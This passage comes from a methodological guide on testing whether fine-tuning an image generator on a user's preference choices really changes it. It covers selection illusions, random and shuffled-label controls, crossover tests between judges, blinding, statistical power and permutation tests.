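| 1 | 4 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 1.42 | 1.03 | 0 |
| 3 | 12 | 1.63 | 1.03 | 0 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.77 | 1.03 | 0 |
| 5 | 20 | 1.87 | 1.03 | 0 |

The last two columns show that the generator is no better in round five than in round one, though the rise in the third column could easily be mistaken for learning. After 20 rounds, as in the lighthouse example, her favourite would be about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, but her next four images would still be average.

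This illusion doesn't depend on the normal curve. If the images are independent and the user's ranking is stable, the best image so far is equally likely to have come from any of the rounds. The chance of a new favourite is therefore 1/2 in round two, 1/3 in round three and 1/20 in round twenty. Over 20 rounds, she would replace her favourite 2.6 times on average. She might think the tool made steady progress and then converged on her taste, although it never adapted to her.

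The rounds are no longer independent if the tool makes variations of the user's last pick or, like the feedback method HERO, reuses the noise behind chosen images. The newest batch can then actually be better even if the generator's weights stay the same. To see what the generator does by default, the user needs images from fresh noise.

### How much of the pick's advantage is real?

The image that seems best to a judge may just be one she overrated. As before, her impression of an image is her settled liking plus error, and r is the correlation between her first and second ratings. On average, only a share r of an impression's distance from the mean reflects settled liking. If settled liking has a standard deviation of 1, impressions have a standard deviation of 1/√r. The best of four images then seems to be 1.03/√r above the mean, but her settled liking for it is only 1.03 × √r above the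 mean.

| Correlation between her two ratings | Apparent advantage, best of 4 | Real advantage, best of 4 | Real advantage, best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.87 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 0.92 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.32 |
| 0.2 | 2.30 | 0.46 | 0.84 |

An erratic judge is therefore more impressed by her picks but gains less from them. With a correlation of 0.2, she does worse choosing from 20 images than a judge with a correlation of 0.8 does choosing from four. If she rates her favourite again later, the score will probably fall because of regression to the mean, even if her taste hasn't changed.

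The advantage is even smaller for other people. In the earlier example, where private taste had as much influence as shared taste and the correlation was 0.8, the best of four gave the judge a real advantage of 0.92. Another person would gain only half of that, 0.46, because the other half reflects the judge's private taste.

### How much training can selection imitate?

An improvement that looks like the effect of training may come from selection alone. Zhang and Liu compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium before and after reinforcement learning with Flow-GRPO. The reward came from GenEval, which uses a program to check objects, counts, colours and positions, so the criterion was clear and no human judgements were involved. For five of the six skills in the test, the untrained model needed 4 to 10 attempts to produce a correct image as reliably as the trained model did in one. Using the same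 program to choose the best of eight images from the untrained model achieved 90% of the gain from training on those skills.

The results were different for object positions. The untrained model put objects in the requested places in 16% of its images, and the trained model did so in 94%. 128 attempts with the untrained model did not match one with the trained model. Selection can only pick from what the untrained model sometimes produces, whereas the trained model apparently learned something about layout from many prompts that it could use on new ones.

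These comparisons assume that the picker recognises a correct image whenever there is one. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) tested the same pair of generators on 398 new prompts with more realistic pickers. A perfect picker needed about eight images from the untrained generator to match one from the trained generator. When a language model that accepts images chose from 16 untrained images, the result was 9.3 percentage points behind the trained generator, according to two automatic checkers. Two checks by people found smaller gaps of 5.5 and 6.5 points. On the four fifths of prompts that didn't ask for a position, choosing from 16 images did about as well as training.

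A fair comparison of two generators therefore gives both the same number of attempts and the same picker. If the user puts her favourite from 20 rounds next to the first lighthouse the base model made, she is comparing the best of 80 images with a random one.

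## Which controls show that the feedback caused the change?

Imagine that the user now makes a fairer comparison. She fine-tunes the generator on her lighthouse choices, then compares one image from her model with one from the base model for each of many new prompts. Without knowing which is which, she prefers her model's image 70% of the time. (This figure and the later ones about her models are illustrative.)

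The generator has changed, and she likes the change. But fine-tuning trained the model further, exposed it to a particular set of images and used her choices, and any of these could explain the 70%. Researchers can separate these effects by training more models that each differ from hers in one respect.

### Random picks

In a random-selection control, a program picks one image at random from each set of four that the user saw. Developers then fine-tune the base model on these picks, using the same number of images, settings and training steps as for the model trained on the user's own choices. If the user prefers the randomly trained model to the base model 55% of the time, retraining itself accounts for part of the user's preference for the model trained on those choices.

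Tuning a model on random picks can improve it. With unlimited random picks and a perfect fit, the tuned model would be identical to the base model, but a few hundred picks are never perfectly typical, and developers may mix in photographs, as Wu and colleagues did. Guidance can also have an effect, because a model trained on strongly guided images may learn to follow prompts more closely without guidance. Using guidance again during generation then adds to this.

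*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train language models on maths problems. Normally, a correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, but in one version each answer received 0 or 1 at random, with equal probability. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in maths, random rewards raised accuracy on a standard test by 21.4 percentage points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. If the only comparison had been with the base model, all 29.1 points would have been attributed to the correct rewards, although they beat random rewards by only 7.7. A control without any rewards would have missed this, because the model doesn't change if every answer gets 0.

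In their 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping. Clipping limits how far one update can change the probability of an answer, and this can amplify habits the model already has. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes code as part of its reasoning without running it, and training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers containing code from 65% to over 90%. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. But if these accuracy rates had stayed the same, even using code in every answer would have raised overall accuracy by only about 11.5 points, so the increase in code can't be the whole explanation.

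*Checking the Checkers* (2026) treats the question as open. One rival explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes that random rewards can, by chance, reinforce an ability the model already has. Its experiments trained a model with random rewards on meaningless strings of text, and the results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a maths problem.

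Something similar could happen with images. If the base model often made soft, symmetrical lighthouses and retraining on random picks made these more common, the user would see an improvement that her choices had not caused. Random rewards mostly failed to help Llama and OLMo models, so a control result from one base model is weak evidence about another. Developers need to run the random-picks control on the generator they use.

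The control should also be a separate session in which a program picks at random from the first round onwards. When a tool makes variations of the user's last pick, the four images in round twenty already reflect her nineteen earlier choices, so even a random pick from them partly reflects her taste.

### The same pairs with random winners

Developers who train on preference pairs can also use a shuffled-label control. They keep every pair but record a winner at random, then train a control model on these labels. The control model trains on the same images as the user's model, so any difference between the two must come from the user's choices or from random variation in training.

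Shuffling the winners can give a different result from random selection because judges can also influence which images form a pair. For HPDv3++, they picked the best and worst of six images. Shuffling the winners keeps these extreme pairs, whereas pairing images at random does not. If developers fine-tune only on the winners, shuffling amounts to picking one image at random from each pair.

In Diffusion-DPO, let g be the model's improvement over the base model on the first image of a pair relative to the second, multiplied by the constant c. The loss is −log sigmoid(g) if the first image won and −log sigmoid(−g) if the second did. With a fair coin, the average loss is

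−½ log sigmoid(g) − ½ log sigmoid(−g)

When winners are assigned at random, the expected loss is lowest at g = 0, where the model favours neither image more than the base model did. Random labels therefore don't push the model in any direction on average, but a particular set of them can. If 400 pairs each contain one orange sky and one blue sky, chance alone will typically move orange's share of the wins 2.5 percentage points away from 50%. A model that trains hard on those labels may end up producing slightly more orange skies or slightly more blue ones. Repeating the shuffle several times, with a different training seed each time, shows how far models drift by chance.

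When training uses scores instead of winners, shuffling the existing scores is a better control than inventing new ones, because invented scores might have a different spread, which would itself affect training. Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, describe this control for a language model that earns small bonuses for some of its answers. The control shuffles the bonuses among the answers in a group that share the majority's conclusion. The average, the spread and any ties stay the same, but the bonuses are no longer tied to the answers that earned them. With images, the scores could be shuffled among the images for one prompt.

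In another experiment, Gwak and Ritter used 413 pairs of correct answers to maths problems. The winner was the answer that scored higher on a measure of how the model's uncertainty varied over the text. After preference training, the model's average accuracy on four tests was 3.12 points above the base model's. A control with randomly chosen pairs and random winners gained 1.87 points. The difference of 1.25 points could be zero (95% confidence interval −0.90 to 3.47). Another scoring rule, based on the model's confidence, gained 0.91 points, less than the random control. Before the preference training, Gwak and Ritter had fine-tuned all these models on correct answers from the pairs, which may explain much of the random control's gain.

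### Reversed choices and graded noise

Developers can also swap the winner and loser in every pair. If the user's choices made skies more orange, the opposite choices should make them less orange. This is especially useful when retraining has an effect of its own, because that effect should appear in both models. If the effects simply add up, then

effect of the choices = (change with real labels − change with reversed labels) ÷ 2

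effect of everything else = (change with real labels + change with reversed labels) ÷ 2

For example, suppose a measure of vividness rises by 8 points with the real labels and by 2 with the reversed ones. If we compared the result only with the base model, we would attribute all 8 points to the choices, but they contributed only 3, and the rest of the procedure contributed 5.

How much the judge likes the images is a less reliable measure here, because a generator is easier to spoil than to improve. Diffusion-DPO can make a model worse at both images in a pair, so a judge who hates the reversed model's images may be reacting to general damage rather than to the opposite of her taste. Comparing the reversed model with several shuffled ones helps, because they may have similar damage.

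The maths experiments include one gain that did not depend on correct feedback and one that did. Shao and colleagues found problems on which the model's most frequent answer was wrong, then rewarded it for giving that answer. Accuracy still rose by 24.1 points, so the gain can't have come from rewarding correct answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) trained the same model on calculation problems that had not leaked into its earlier training. Accuracy rose steadily with correct rewards, stayed about the same or made small, unstable gains with random or incorrect rewards, and quickly collapsed with inverted rewards. This is the pattern we would expect if the feedback matters, and it is another reason to test image generators on new prompts.

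Between the real and the reversed labels lies a whole scale. Developers can flip a random share f of the labels. If one image would win a share m of the comparisons with the real labels, flipping changes this to

0.5 + (m − 0.5)(1 − 2f)

When no labels are reversed (f = 0), the model trains on the judge's own choices. At f = 50%, the labels carry no information, as in the shuffled-label control, and at f = 100% they are all reversed. The effect of the judge's choices should therefore shrink towards zero as f approaches 50%, then change direction. Random variation between training runs is unlikely to produce that pattern across several models.

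However, the effect does not necessarily shrink evenly. The table shows what the ideal tuned generator does when β = 0.1, using the earlier example of judges who prefer vivid lighthouses by 60% to 40%.

| Labels flipped | Vivid wins in the data | Vivid share of the output |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 98% |
| 10% | 58% | 96% |
| 25% | 55% | 88% |
| 40% | 52% | 69% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 45% | 12% |
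| 100% | 40% | 2% |

Flipping 10% of the labels hardly changes the output, even though the output depends entirely on the labels. Wang and colleagues reversed 10% of their comparisons, and the test score fell only slightly. This showed that their method tolerates some noise, but not how much the comparisons had contributed. To measure that contribution, developers would need some models trained with 40% or more of the labels flipped.

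### Another person's choices

The user's model could pass all these tests by learning things that nearly everyone likes, such as sharp focus and normal hands. To isolate her taste, developers can ask another judge to choose between the same pairs of images and fine-tune a second model on those choices. If the user likes the second model's images as much as those from her own, her model has learned only what appeals to both of them. That may be enough for a general-purpose product, but it wouldn't show that the tool has learned her taste.

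The table lists the comparisons, with illustrative win rates as judged by the user.

| Model | Win rate against the base model | What a difference from the user's own model rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the user's own choices | 70% | |
| Base model | 50% (by definition) | That fine-tuning changed nothing she cares about |
| Fine-tuned on random picks | 55% | That retraining alone explains the change |
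| Fine-tuned on her pairs with random winners | 54% | That the images in the pairs explain it |
| Fine-tuned on her pairs with 25% of labels flipped | 63% | That the accuracy of the labels makes no difference |
| Fine-tuned on her pairs with all labels reversed | 37% | That the change has the same direction whatever she chooses |
| Fine-tuned on another judge's choices between the same pairs | 59% | That general appeal explains everything |

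Comparing two tuned models directly gives a clearer answer than comparing each with the base model. For example, one tuned model might beat the base model 70% of the time and another 59% of the time. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the first should beat the second about 62% of the time.

### A crossover between two judges

Two judges and two models are enough for a test that needs no stated criterion:

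1. Judges A and B separately choose between the same pairs of images, all from the base model.
2. Developers fine-tune one model on A's choices and another on B's, with the same settings.
3. Both models generate an image for each of a set of new prompts, using the same starting noise.
4. For each prompt, both judges pick the image they prefer without knowing which model made it.

Suppose, for illustration, that judge A picks model A's images over model B's 62% of the time, and judge B picks them 45% of the time. The 17-point gap measures the taste that training transferred to the models. If model A simply made sharper images, both judges would pick them more often, which would not create a gap unless they valued sharpness differently. The gap is also the sum of two preferences, since judge A favours her own model by 12 points above an even split and judge B favours his by 5.

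| A picks model A | B picks model A | Gap | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 45% | 17 points | The models have picked up some of each judge's taste |
| 62% | 62% | 0 | Model A has more general appeal |
| 70% | 60% | 10 points | Model A has more general appeal, and some taste was also transferred |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | The models learned nothing useful, or the judges share the same taste |

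In the third row, B prefers A's model to his own. This could happen if A was the more consistent judge and the model learned more from her choices about faults that both of them dislike. The gap still shows some personal taste, because A likes that model more than B does.

Both judges can use their taste to compare new images even if they can't explain what "pleasing" means, and researchers don't have to choose a feature to measure. A gap is evidence that the judges' choices influenced the models and that the judges endorse the result on unseen images.

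The test only detects differences in taste. If A and B want the same lighthouses, the gap will be zero even when the training has worked, so researchers also need a shuffled-label control. They can make the test more sensitive by recruiting judges who each answer consistently but disagree with each other on many of the training pairs. If both judges give the opposite of their settled answer 10% of the time, every gap shrinks to 80% of its true size, so an observed gap of 17 points would mean a true gap of about 21.

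Luck in training can also produce a gap. For example, model A might come out slightly bluer by accident, and judge A might happen to like blue more than judge B does. Such accidents are equally likely to favour B, so they tend to cancel out over several training seeds or pairs of judges. With more judges, each person can choose between images from their own model and from somebody else's.

It matters that the judges choose between images from the base model. If A had instead spent twenty rounds with her own changing generator, she might have got used to its style, as in the loop Wei and colleagues describe. She would then prefer model A because its style was familiar, rather than because it had learned her original taste.

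### Comparing images from the same noise

The crossover gives both models the same starting noise because good or bad luck with the noise could otherwise hide a small difference. For one prompt, let σ² be the variance in image scores across sampling seeds, and assume it is the same for both models. Let ρ be the correlation between the scores of the two models' images when they start from the same noise. Then

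variance of the difference between two images = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

With separate noise, ρ is zero and the variance is 2σ². If sharing a seed raises ρ to 0.8, the variance falls to 0.4σ², so a fifth as many pairs will estimate the average difference equally well. Sharing a seed also makes the change easier to see, because the same lighthouse may appear twice, once with a grey sky and once with an orange one.

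A same-seed comparison can't remove variation from the training seed, because all of a model's images share the chance effects of its training. If one model learned by chance to make greener seas, the extra green can appear in all 1,000 comparisons. Developers have to repeat the training to find out whether the same choices would produce greener seas again.

The comparison also becomes less precise when fine-tuning changes the whole composition. Fixed noise preserved most of the layout for Yue and Vance, but they used a single unchanged model. The same noise will probably still produce a similar picture after light fine-tuning, but after heavier fine-tuning it might produce a close-up of a lamp room in one model and a distant harbour in the other. The correlation ρ then falls towards zero, and the pair is little better than two images from unrelated noise. The comparison is still fair, since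 neither model gets better noise on average. Developers can check how much precision is lost by scoring some same-seed pairs and estimating ρ.

Judges who see one pair at a time may miss a loss of variety. A model that draws nearly the same attractive lighthouse from every seed could win most comparisons, so judges should sometimes see several images from each model together. The seeds and prompts should be new, and both models should run in the same setup.

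### A known target

If none of these comparisons shows a difference, the user's choices may have been too inconsistent for the model to learn from. The learning rate may also have been too low, or a program may have mixed up the left and right images. Researchers need a positive control, a run of the same procedure with a known target, to tell whether the procedure would have detected successful steering.

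Vodrahalli and Zou (2024), in *ArtWhisperer*, built a game that shows how to set such a target. Players saw a target image and tried to make Stable Diffusion 2.1 generate something similar by rewriting the prompt. After every attempt, they saw their new image and a score from 0 to 100. The score was based on the image's similarity to the target according to CLIP, a network that turns images and text into comparable lists of numbers. The 2,250 players made 51,026 attempts at 191 targets.

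Vodrahalli and Zou kept the sampling seed and all other settings fixed for each target, so changes in the image came from the player's words. To make sure players could get reasonably close to each target, they generated images from its original caption or prompt with 50 seeds and kept the seed that gave the closest match. A test of feedback needs a similar check, because fine-tuning on choices can make an image more or less common only if the base model can already produce it.

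The average score rose from 51.9 on a player's first prompt to 70.3 on the last. But only 48.6% of new prompts improved the score and 10.2% left it roughly unchanged, so about two in five made it worse. Some of the rise may come from players stopping after a good result. Vodrahalli and Zou don't compare the players with a program that reworded prompts at random and stopped by the same rule, so the rise may overstate how well players could steer the image generator.

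The players didn't pick between images, and nobody retrained the generator. To adapt the idea, researchers could run the full fine-tuning procedure with three kinds of target:

- A program always picks the bluer image. If the tuned model doesn't make bluer images, something is wrong with the training.
- A person follows the same rule. If this fails after the program has succeeded, the problem probably lies in the interface or in how people use it.
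- A person picks whichever image looks more like a target picture. Nobody tells her which features matter, so the task is closer to an unclear criterion, but researchers can still check whether new images have moved towards the target.

Researchers should check any change in the images by eye as well as with a program, because in a separate study with 140 paid players, a CLIP-based score correlated at only 0.579 with the players' own ratings of their images.

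The positive control should also be about as hard as the real task. A procedure that can teach a generator to use more blue may be unable to teach it a subtle kind of composition. In the game, players needed fewer attempts to reach a good score for cities and nature than for art and fantasy. If the real test uses 400 choices from a judge who is often inconsistent, the program should also make 400 choices and sometimes pick the less blue image. If the model learns several such targets but the user's own choices have no effect, her choices most likely contained less usable information, though her taste may also be harder to learn than any of the targets.

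### Why judges shouldn't know which model they are judging

A judge who knows that an image comes from "her" model may see her own taste in it. Research on choice blindness suggests this could easily happen. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of female faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

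The participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including swaps they mentioned later, the total was no more than 26%. They didn't notice more often when the two faces looked less alike. Their explanations for choices they hadn't made were as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices. Some mentioned features that only the woman in the photo in their hand had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman.

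In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) repeated the swap on a computer with 80 people. Participants could press a button to say they preferred the other face, but they accepted the wrong face in 77% of the swapped trials. In another version, the program dragged the cursor towards the wrong side and then showed the face the person had wanted. People rejected that face 59% of the time. When they later saw some of these pairs again, their odds of choosing their original favourite were about 2.6 times lower. An ordinary swap had no significant effect on later choices. So a false belief about what one chose can change a later preference, though perhaps not reliably.

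These experiments concern choices people had made only seconds earlier, and no participant had to recognise their own taste in a new picture. Still, a user's explanation of why an image from her model is exactly what she wanted is only weak evidence that the model has learned from her, because she might explain an image from the shuffled-label control just as fluently.

Participants' expectations about the technology are another problem. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) falsely told some people that they would get help solving word puzzles. The first experiment had 255 participants after exclusions. One group expected no help. A second was told that the difficulty would adapt to their errors, and a third was told that an AI would adapt it by reading their heart rate and facial expressions through a webcam.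 All three groups got the same 20 puzzles in random order.

People who believed in the error-based system expected to do better than the group that expected no help, and they rated their performance higher afterwards. The webcam story had no significant effect on these ratings. But both groups with imaginary help agreed more strongly that the puzzles had adapted well, with averages of 4.30 and 4.00 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.54 for the group without help. They solved 71.1% and 67.6% of the puzzles, and the group without help solved 70.6%, but these differences were not significant.

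In the second experiment, 75 people (after exclusions) solved 40 puzzles with the supposed webcam AI and 40 without it, in either order. They rated their performance before and after the puzzles, and these ratings averaged 4.31 out of 7 with the AI and 2.93 without it. The ratings made after the puzzles still differed significantly, although people had solved 61.2% of the puzzles with the AI and 60.8% without it.

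Kosch and colleagues could use the puzzle scores to show that the help was imaginary. People judging how pleasing an image is have no such score to check their impressions against, so a user who reads that the tool is "learning from your choices" may see improvement in four random images of lighthouses.

To test a live tool, researchers can give some users a sham version that displays the same messages but ignores their clicks and generates every image from fresh noise with the base model. The real tool's images must get higher ratings than the sham's. If the real tool makes variations of the user's last pick, both groups should also rate new images generated from fresh noise.

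When judges compare finished models, the program should hide the models' names and put each model's images on the left and right equally often. Whoever runs the session shouldn't know the order either. Judges may still be able to identify a model from its images, for example if it tints everything orange. Researchers can ask judges at the end to guess which model learned from their choices. A correct guess is hard to interpret, because the judge may have spotted the tint or recognised pictures that suit her taste. It helps to ask her how she could tell.

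## How large must a test be, and how should it be analysed?

Suppose twenty judges each choose between 20 pairs of images, without a stated criterion. Developers want to know whether training on these 400 choices moves a generator towards what the judges like, so they plan this experiment:

1. They fine-tune five models on the true choices, each with its own training seed.
2. They fine-tune five more on the same pairs with shuffled winners, using a new shuffle and a new training seed each time.
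3. For each of 200 new prompts, every tuned model and the base model make an image from the same starting noise.
4. The same twenty judges compare each tuned model's images with the base model's. A program hides the models' names and puts the two images in random left-right order.

This makes 2,000 comparisons, or 100 per judge. Each judge sees ten images from every tuned model and never sees the same prompt twice. A judge who favours the base model, or a prompt that suits it, therefore affects all ten tuned models about equally. Each tuned model's result is its win rate against the base model over 200 comparisons.

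### How many comparisons a win rate needs

If fine-tuning made no difference that judges cared about, each comparison would be a coin flip. In 100 independent comparisons, the tuned model would win 60 or more 2.8% of the time, and 61 or more 1.8% of the time. A two-sided test also counts equally lopsided losses, which doubles these figures to p-values of 5.7% and 3.5%. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme when there is no effect. The tuned model therefore needs at least 61 wins for a p-value below 0.05.

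With so few comparisons, it is easy to miss a real effect. A model that truly wins 60% of the time would reach 61 wins in only 46% of such tests. Researchers usually want this probability, called the test's power, to be at least 80%. For a true win rate p, that takes about

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

comparisons. The 1.96 comes from the 0.05 threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

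| True win rate | Independent comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 47 |
| 60% | 195 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 52% | 4,900 |

Many published tests of image generators have been smaller than this. Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, surveyed 37 papers, mostly from 2017 to 2022. Only 20 used human judges, and many of those assessed fewer than 100 images per model. Eighteen of the 20 gave the number of images, 11 the number of judges and four the number of ratings per image. None reported how much the judges agreed.

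Otani and colleagues then tested how much the size of an evaluation matters by collecting ratings of four generators' images for 1,000 captions and repeatedly drawing smaller random sets of captions. With few captions, the ranking of the generators could change by chance. They conclude that a stable ranking took more than 100 captions, although elsewhere in the paper they say more than 500. Neither number is a general rule, because the four generators' average realism ratings ranged from 1.77 to 3.09 out of 5, whereas a fine-tuned model is likely to be much closer to its base model.

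The number and choice of judges mattered too. For each of 13 captions, Otani and colleagues collected 60 ratings of a real photograph and 60 of an image from Stable Diffusion. When they sampled only a few of the 60 ratings, the generated images sometimes seemed to match the captions better than the photographs did. In a separate pilot, Stable Diffusion's average realism rating was 3.81 with lightly screened judges and 2.65 with judges whom the crowdsourcing platform had recognised for good work. More specific questions and answer labels also raised agreement between judges, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, from 0.18 to 0.39 for realism and from 0.07 to 0.26 for matching the caption. Erratic answers pull a win rate towards 50%, so a test needs more comparisons to detect a preference when judges are less consistent.

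*SCOOTER* (2025) criticises the protocol that Otani and colleagues propose for giving inexperienced researchers too little guidance on statistical analysis. A more recent audit suggests that such guidance is still needed, though it covers generated text rather than images. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers from language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Only 9% reported statistical measures for their human evaluations, and none used a power calculation to choose the sample size. The medians were 170 samples and three judges. A test with 170 independent pairwise comparisons would reliably detect a win rate of 61%, but would detect one of 55% only about a quarter of the time.

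### More comparisons cannot replace more training runs

Suppose a model's true win rate varies between training seeds with a standard deviation of 4 points. This figure is an assumption, because the measurements of this variation described earlier used FID. Even with unlimited comparisons, the difference in win rate between one model trained on true choices and one trained on shuffled labels would have a standard error of 4 × √2 = 5.7 points. With five models on each side, the standard error would fall to 4 × √(2/5) = 2.5 points.

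Error from the limited number of comparisons comes on top. With k runs on each side and n comparisons per run, the standard error in percentage points is

√(2/k × (4² + 50²/n))

where 50²/n is the variance of a win rate near 50%.

| Runs on each side | Comparisons per run | Total comparisons | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 400 | 7.5 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 6.1 points |
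| 1 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 5.7 points |
| 5 | 200 | 2,000 | 3.4 points |
| 10 | 100 | 2,000 | 2.9 points |

Spreading 2,000 comparisons over five training runs on each side gives a much better estimate than collecting 20,000 on a single pair of models. For a small fine-tuning job, the extra training may cost less than the judges' time.

When researchers report repeated runs, readers need to know which step was repeated. *DeDPO* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) trained generators on preference pairs, a quarter labelled by people and the rest by an AI model. The method uses the human labels to correct for systematic errors in the AI labels. In one experiment with Stable Diffusion 1.5, it reached an average PickScore of 21.91, compared with 21.88 for ordinary Diffusion-DPO, which had human labels for every pair.

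To rule out luck, Pham and colleagues performed 15 "independent test runs" with different random seeds. Their model's PickScore had a standard deviation of 0.0076, and they conclude that the gains are robust against "random initializations". But they don't mention retraining, and "test runs" suggests that they generated new images from the same trained models. If so, the 15 runs show only how much the score varies with the seed used to generate images.

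The gap of 0.03 is about four times that standard deviation, so sampling alone is unlikely to explain it, but chance differences between training runs might. In the FID experiment described earlier, retraining moved a model's score 3.2 times as much as resampling did. If the same ratio held here, retraining would move each model's PickScore by about 0.024 and the gap between two models by about 0.034, more than the gap Pham and colleagues found.

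### The permutation test

Suppose the planned experiment produces these win rates against the base model, listed from highest to lowest:

| Training labels | Win rates of the five models | Average |
|---|---|---|
| True choices | 67%, 63%, 60%, 57%, 53% | 60% |
| Shuffled | 58%, 54%, 52%, 49%, 47% | 52% |

The two groups overlap. If the developers had trained only one model of each kind, the shuffled one would have had a 3 in 25 chance of coming out ahead.

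A permutation test measures how often chance alone would separate the groups this well. If the labels made no difference, the ten win rates would have been the same whichever five models were called "true choices". There are 252 ways to choose five models out of ten. For each one, a program subtracts the average win rate of the other five models from that of the chosen five. Six of the 252 arrangements, including the real one, give a difference of at least 8 points, so the one-sided p-value is 6/252 = 0.024. A one-sided test is reasonable if the developers predicted in advance that true choices would do better. The two-sided p-value is 12/252 = 0.048.

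With five models in each group, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/252, or about 0.004, which occurs when every model trained on true choices outscores every model trained on shuffled ones. With three models in each group, there are only 20 arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.05 for a one-sided test and 0.10 for a two-sided test.

The test also assumes that the runs would be interchangeable if the judges' choices carried no information. This isn't quite true of the planned experiment, because the five models in the first group share one set of choices, while each control has its own shuffled set. Even random choices lean slightly one way by chance, and all five models would learn the same bias. Developers can avoid this by collecting a separate set of choices for each model in the first group, though that takes five times as many judgements.

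On these figures, the judges' choices probably moved the generator in a direction they like, but the size of the effect is much less certain. A standard calculation from the spread of the ten win rates gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 15 points. The developers could have worked out before seeing any results that this design had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of nine or ten points, and that it would miss a difference of five points more often than not.

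### Votes that share a judge, a prompt or a model

Pooling the comparisons would overstate the evidence because the votes are not independent. The 200 votes about one model are all affected by any accidents in its training, votes on one prompt by its difficulty, and a judge's 100 votes by her taste. Models trained on true choices won 600 out of 1,000 comparisons, and those trained on shuffled choices won 520 out of 1,000. Treating all 2,000 votes as independent would give a two-sided p-value of about 0.0003 instead of 0.048.

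If votes come in groups of m, and two votes in the same group have a correlation of ρ, then

equivalent number of independent votes = total votes ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Even a weak correlation matters in large groups of votes. If a judge's votes have a correlation of only 0.02, 100 of them carry about as much information as 34 independent ones.

In *AnyStyle* (2026), which presents a method for restyling 3D scenes, 40 people each compared the same 20 sets of images, giving 800 answers about which method had applied the style better. If answers about the same set had a correlation of 0.1, the 800 would carry about as much information as 163 independent answers, and a test that treated all 800 as independent would overstate the certainty of its result.

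One remedy is to combine the votes on each pair before testing. *Alchemist* (2025) used three professional judges per pair and applied a binomial test to their majority verdicts. It tested four qualities separately, including aesthetic appeal and visual faults. Four independent tests at the 0.05 level have a 19% chance of producing at least one false alarm, so researchers should say in advance which quality decides the outcome, or set a stricter threshold.

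Majority verdicts can also make a preference look stronger than it is. In *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium using real photographs as the preferred images. Eighteen judges compared the result with the base model on 60 prompts, and a prompt counted as a win if most of them preferred the tuned model. Its win rate was 73.33% for both anime and concept art. But if each judge had picked the tuned model with a probability of only 60% on every prompt, it would have won the majority on 74% of the prompts, tied on 13% and lost on 13%. A win rate per prompt is therefore not comparable with a win rate per vote.

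Each of these categories had only 15 prompts, so 73.33% means 11 wins. Chance alone would produce at least 11 wins about 6% of the time, and the 95% confidence interval for the win rate runs from 48% to 89%. The combined result of 22 wins in 30 is harder to attribute to chance (two-sided p = 0.016).

Researchers can also keep every vote and use a mixed-effects model, which estimates how much the votes in each group move together. For the planned experiment, it could be

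log odds that the tuned model wins = a + b × T + run + prompt + judge

T is 1 for models trained on true choices and 0 for models trained on shuffled ones, so b measures the effect of the choices. The last three terms adjust for each training run, prompt and judge. The statistical model treats them as random draws centred on zero and estimates how widely each kind varies. If win rates differ a lot between runs trained on the same kind of choices, b is estimated less precisely, however many votes there are.

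The permutation test takes the 200 prompts and twenty judges as given, whereas a mixed-effects model also estimates how far the result might differ for other prompts and judges. Researchers can add a term that lets b vary from judge to judge, which shows whether everyone likes the change a little or some like it a lot and others dislike it. However, five runs on each side are too few to estimate reliably how much runs vary. The software may estimate that they don't vary at all, and it then treats votes about the same model almost as if they were independent. With so few runs, the permutation test is the safer basis for the verdict.

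### Ties

*Score Replacement with Bounded Deviation for Rare Prompt Generation* (2025) reports a study in which 25 people compared 48 pairs of images and could answer "same". Researchers who allow such ties have to decide how to count them. Suppose a tuned model wins 70 comparisons, loses 50 and ties 80. Its win rate is 58% if the ties are excluded and 55% if each tie counts as half a win.

The evidence is about the same whether ties are dropped or counted as half a win, because ties don't favour either model. The 70 wins and 50 losses give a two-sided p-value of about 0.08. Treating the 55% as 110 wins in 200 ordinary comparisons would give about 0.18, which is too high because half-points vary less than coin flips. The 58% is the win rate when judges had a preference, while the 55% also reflects how often they had none. Researchers should report wins, losses and ties, and choose the main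 measure before they see the data.

### Choosing a model after seeing the results

Fine-tuning programs usually save several copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. If developers test them all and report the best one, they repeat the mistake of the user who took her favourite of many lighthouses as a sign of learning. Suppose ten checkpoints are all exactly as good as the base model, and judges assess each in 100 separate comparisons. The best checkpoint will win about 58% on average, and there is a 16% chance that at least one will win 61 or more. Neighbouring checkpoints tend to be similar, which reduces the problem in practice but doesn't remove it.

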